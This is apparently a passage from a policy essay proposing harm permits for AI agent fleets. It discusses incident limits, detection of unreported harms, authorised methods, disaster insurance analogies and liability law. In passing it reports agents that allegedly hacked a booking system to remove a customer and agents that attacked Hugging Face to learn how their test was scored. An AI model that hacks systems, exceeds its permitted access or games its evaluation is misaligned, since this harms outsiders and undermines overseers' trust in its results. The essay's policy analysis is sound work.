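| Annual limit | Chance of passing it if the average is still 20 | If the average has risen to 30 | If the average has doubled to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
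| 20 | 44% | 96% | Almost 100% |
| 25 | 11% | 79% | 99% |
| 30 | 1.3% | 45% | 94% |

With a limit of 30 incidents, officials would miss a 50% rise in harm in more than half of the years in which it happened. Using two thresholds would help. Passing 25 incidents could trigger an inspection of the developer's logs, which does little damage if the cause is chance. Each incident after the thirtieth could carry the ordinary $10,000 penalty, so a developer would not lose its whole business over one extra incident.

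The trade-off is easier for large fleets. A fleet expected to have 200 incidents a year would exceed a limit of 240 in fewer than 1% of years if its rate stayed the same, and would almost certainly exceed it if the rate rose by half. For a small developer that expects one incident every five years, an annual count is nearly useless, so officials would have to pool its incidents with other developers' under a general permit.

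A fixed number of permitted incidents also limits growth. If the fleet doubled to 20 million tasks without becoming safer, it would be expected to cause 40 incidents and probably exceed the limit of 30. The developer would have to halve its rate of harm or ask for a higher limit. If it asked, officials could check how many other fleets were visiting the same businesses.

The permit should limit more than the number of incidents, because 30 incidents could all happen at one hotel, or a single one could cost $1 million. It might exclude any loss above $10,000 and require an investigation whenever a business has two incidents in a year. If 20 incidents are spread at random over 200,000 businesses, the chance that any business has two is about one in a thousand. A repeat is therefore strong evidence of a problem that the developer can find and fix, like the one at the 30 hotels with the old booking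 system.

### Finding the incidents

A limit works only if someone can count the incidents and trace them to the right fleet. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) gives the example of a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that sends millions of queries an hour to another company's service and slows it down for everyone else. The affected company can see the traffic but cannot identify the account behind it, and the deployer may not notice the problem. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that the company running an agent may not see the later effects of the agent's actions, and suggests having agents report incidents they cause or observe.

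Existing records would miss most of the fleet's harm. *The Law of Stop* (2026) acknowledges that the AI Incident Database includes only publicly reported incidents. The EU AI Act requires some companies to report "serious incidents", but the definition in the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* begins with deaths, serious harm to health and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A hotel's loss of $2,000 in bookings would be unlikely to qualify.

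Wildlife biologists have a method for estimating how many animals they have missed, and officials could use it to estimate how many incidents nobody noticed. Suppose the developer finds 12 incidents in its logs, outsiders report 10, and 6 are on both lists. The developer found 60% of the incidents that outsiders reported, so its 12 are probably about 60% of the total, which would be 20. The two lists contain 16 different incidents, so about four were missed. The estimate will be too low if some incidents are hard for both the developer and outsiders to notice. Officials could therefore set a lower limit for developers with poor records, which would give developers a reason to improve them. Officials could also penalise any incident that a developer knew about and concealed, even if the fleet was below its limit.

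Incidents may not be independent, either. A faulty update could crash 500 websites in an afternoon, and an annual limit would do nothing until the damage was done. The permit could require the agents to pause automatically after a third incident in one day. At the forecast rate, such a pause would happen by chance only about once a century.

### Victims who can refuse or sue

An AI permit should require compensation for each victim, because extra guests at one hotel cannot make up for a crash at another. A wildlife permit might require habitat instead.

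Unlike a wild animal, a hotel can also say in advance what it will accept. Many websites already publish a file listing the pages that automated visitors should avoid. A permit could require agents to obey such instructions, including a limit on the number of visits or a complete refusal. Some businesses would refuse, and the fleet's users would lose those bookings, but respecting the owners' choice seems worth that loss.

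These measures do not help when money cannot repair the harm. If an agent publishes someone's medical records, compensation will not make them private again. The permit should exclude such harms, along with death and injury. Otherwise, the developer could act as if it had already bought the right to violate a person's privacy.

Under a negligence rule, the fleet's 20 victims already bear their own losses once the developer has taken reasonable care, and nobody has to publish the number or consult the hotels. Levy and Perl want authorities to set acceptable failure rates in public, in a way they can defend to the people affected. Even a hotel owner who thinks the government has no business giving a company permission to harm anyone would have more say and receive more money under a permit with a comment period and guaranteed payment than under the negligence rule.

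### When harm is the agent's method

According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), an Australian asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class, and it allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. If the class could not take an extra person, the agent could only get him in by taking someone else's place, so the other customer's loss was a means to its goal and not incidental.

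The developer could reply that the loss was incidental to its own plan of selling a booking service. If officials accepted that, a permit could cover nearly anything an agent did, including the intrusion into Hugging Face. If they looked at the agent's plan instead, they might need an investigation like METR's to find out what it was.

One way to avoid the problem is to follow wildlife permits, which specify the authorised method of taking. The fleet's permit could cover website failures caused by ordinary visits from agents that identify themselves. An agent that hacked a system, used a false name or deleted an outsider's data would be using an unauthorised method. Officials would then need to know only what the agent did. A harmful method that nobody had thought of would also fall outside the permit, so the developer would have no protection until officials had considered it.

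### Disasters and the licences for rockets and reactors

An annual limit does not protect against a rare disaster. A company with a one-in-100,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage would almost always stay below its limit. Its record would be little help in estimating the risk, since even a company with a one-in-four chance of disaster each year would have about a 6% chance of avoiding one for ten years.

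Officials could limit the *expected* harm instead. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends this for human misuse of AI, such as cyberattacks. Analysts would list representative scenarios, estimate how much harm AI adds in each, and track the risk with measures such as test scores. The same approach could apply to agents' own accidents, but the estimate would be only as good as the list of scenarios. A list written before July 2026 might easily have omitted agents attacking Hugging Face to learn how their test was scored.

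UK nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). AI companies more often base their thresholds on what a model can do, which makes it harder to judge how much protection is enough. The nuclear figures depend on detailed models of how a plant can fail, and nobody has comparable models for AI agents.

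The U.S. government also allows commercial space launches, although they may kill bystanders. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses them. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025) explains that the agency accepts some danger to the public but tries to keep it to a small fraction of everyday risks, such as the risk that cars pose to pedestrians.

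A launch company must also show that it can pay for the "maximum probable loss". The FAA's *Financial Responsibility* page warns that this is an estimate based on probabilities and that actual costs may be higher. Under the rules in eCFR, the insurance required for outsiders' claims cannot exceed $500 million or the amount available on the world market, whichever is less. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) put the average requirement at about $99 million per launch.

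Under the U.S. Code's *Paying claims exceeding liability insurance and financial responsibility requirements*, the government may pay up to a further $1.5 billion above the insured amount, adjusted for inflation since 1989, if Congress provides the money. The scheme excludes losses from the licence holder's wilful misconduct. Congress has repeatedly extended its end date, and the version of the statute printed in 2024 covered licences that companies applied for by 30 September 2025.

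The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 spreads the cost of a nuclear accident more widely. Each American nuclear power plant carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large reactors must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The Act limits the industry's liability to that amount and leaves Congress to decide what to do about any further losses.

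*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that researchers concerned about large-scale AI failures already look to nuclear liability law. A shared fund would give AI developers a reason to care about one another's safety, but it would be small because few companies train the most capable models. If ten of them promised $1 billion each, the fund would cover 1% of a $1 trillion disaster. The public would bear the rest, so the companies would still have too little financial reason to prevent it.

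Launch and nuclear licensing therefore rely on more than insurance. Officials also examine the rocket or reactor before it operates. A licence for a test like OpenAI's would similarly have to set conditions for the test itself, for example by requiring the company to monitor the agents' reasoning and get approval before restarting after a serious compromise.

### What the permit should protect its holder from

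The permit has to remove the penalties for the incidents it covers. Criminal charges are harder to deal with, because a developer has to state in its application that it expects to harm 20 businesses, and a prosecutor could use that statement to show that the developer knew of the risk. Few developers would apply honestly without some protection. A court could treat the permit as proof that the disclosed risk was justified, provided that the developer told the truth and kept to the conditions. The permit should not protect a developer whose staff saw an agent enter a hotel's private system and let the agent keep running.

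*Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, an article in Tech Policy Press, proposes a new corporate offence, partly because the usual rule for attributing crimes to companies applies regardless of how good their safeguards are. If legislators created such an offence, courts could start from the conditions of a permit when deciding which harms a company could have prevented.

A law can also protect one party while making another responsible. Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, prosecutors generally cannot charge the person in the driving seat for the way an approved car drives itself, and the company behind the system answers to a regulator. A separate law makes the car's insurer compensate victims. The think tank interface draws on the Act to argue that responsibility for highly autonomous agents should move to developers and others who can prevent harm.

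Courts have usually refused to treat compliance with regulations as a complete defence to a claim for damages. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, compliance with a statute is evidence that someone took care, but a jury can still find them negligent. In the English case *Barr v Biffa Waste* (2012), a landfill operator argued that its environmental permit protected it from neighbours' claims over the smell. The Court of Appeal held that the permit did not take away the neighbours' right to sue. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that federal regulation of nuclear safety did not prevent a jury from awarding punitive damages over plutonium contamination.

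Legislators can choose to give stronger protection. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court blocked claims by a patient whose catheter had burst during a heart procedure, because Congress had barred states from adding their own safety requirements to federal ones for such devices. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a patient who had lost an arm keep her award against a drug company, although federal officials had approved the drug's label. Congress had passed no similar bar for prescription drugs.

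Schwartzstein and Shleifer's *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (2009) gives an economic argument for some protection from liability. Courts make mistakes, so companies face unpredictable lawsuits and may give up activities that would benefit other people. The paper concludes that compliance with safety standards should sometimes rule out liability and sometimes only reduce the penalty. Full immunity seems unnecessary for the fleet, because paying about $2,000 per incident is predictable and affordable. Protection from punitive damages would remove the unpredictable part of its liability and still leave every hotel with its compensation. Legislators should be wary of offering more, since Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, warns that proposed protections from AI liability could bring little meaningful governance in return.

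If the developer already has to pay for all the harm, whether a permit adds anything depends on how many victims actually claim. Shavell (1983; journal version 1984), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four factors that favour either liability or regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the company can pay, whether victims will sue, and what each system costs to run.

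The fleet's developer knows far more about its agents than an official does and can afford to pay, and both factors favour liability. Liability also avoids the cost of supervising companies that do no harm. But a hotel may not know whose agent crashed its website, or may decide that $2,000 is not worth a lawsuit. The first safeguard costs $150,000 and prevents $160,000 of damage, so the developer will save money by leaving it out if more than about 6% of victims fail to claim. A permit can require that safeguard regardless of how many victims sue.

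*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) shows why it can help to combine regulation with liability. In a numerical example, companies could cause accidents costing between $10,000 and $100,000, and the regulator could not tell which companies were more dangerous. With regulation alone, the best rule required each company to spend about $86 on care. If companies had $80,000 each and victims sued 90% of the time, the best requirement fell to $70, because the threat of lawsuits made most companies spend more than that. If companies had only $60,000 each and victims sued half the time, liability added nothing, and the best requirement was again about $86.

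If the hotels lost their right to compensation, officials would therefore have to write a stricter permit without knowing enough to write it well. They might require the first safeguard because its benefits are easy to demonstrate, but they would probably not know about the thirty hotels. A developer that still owed compensation would have a reason to look for them.
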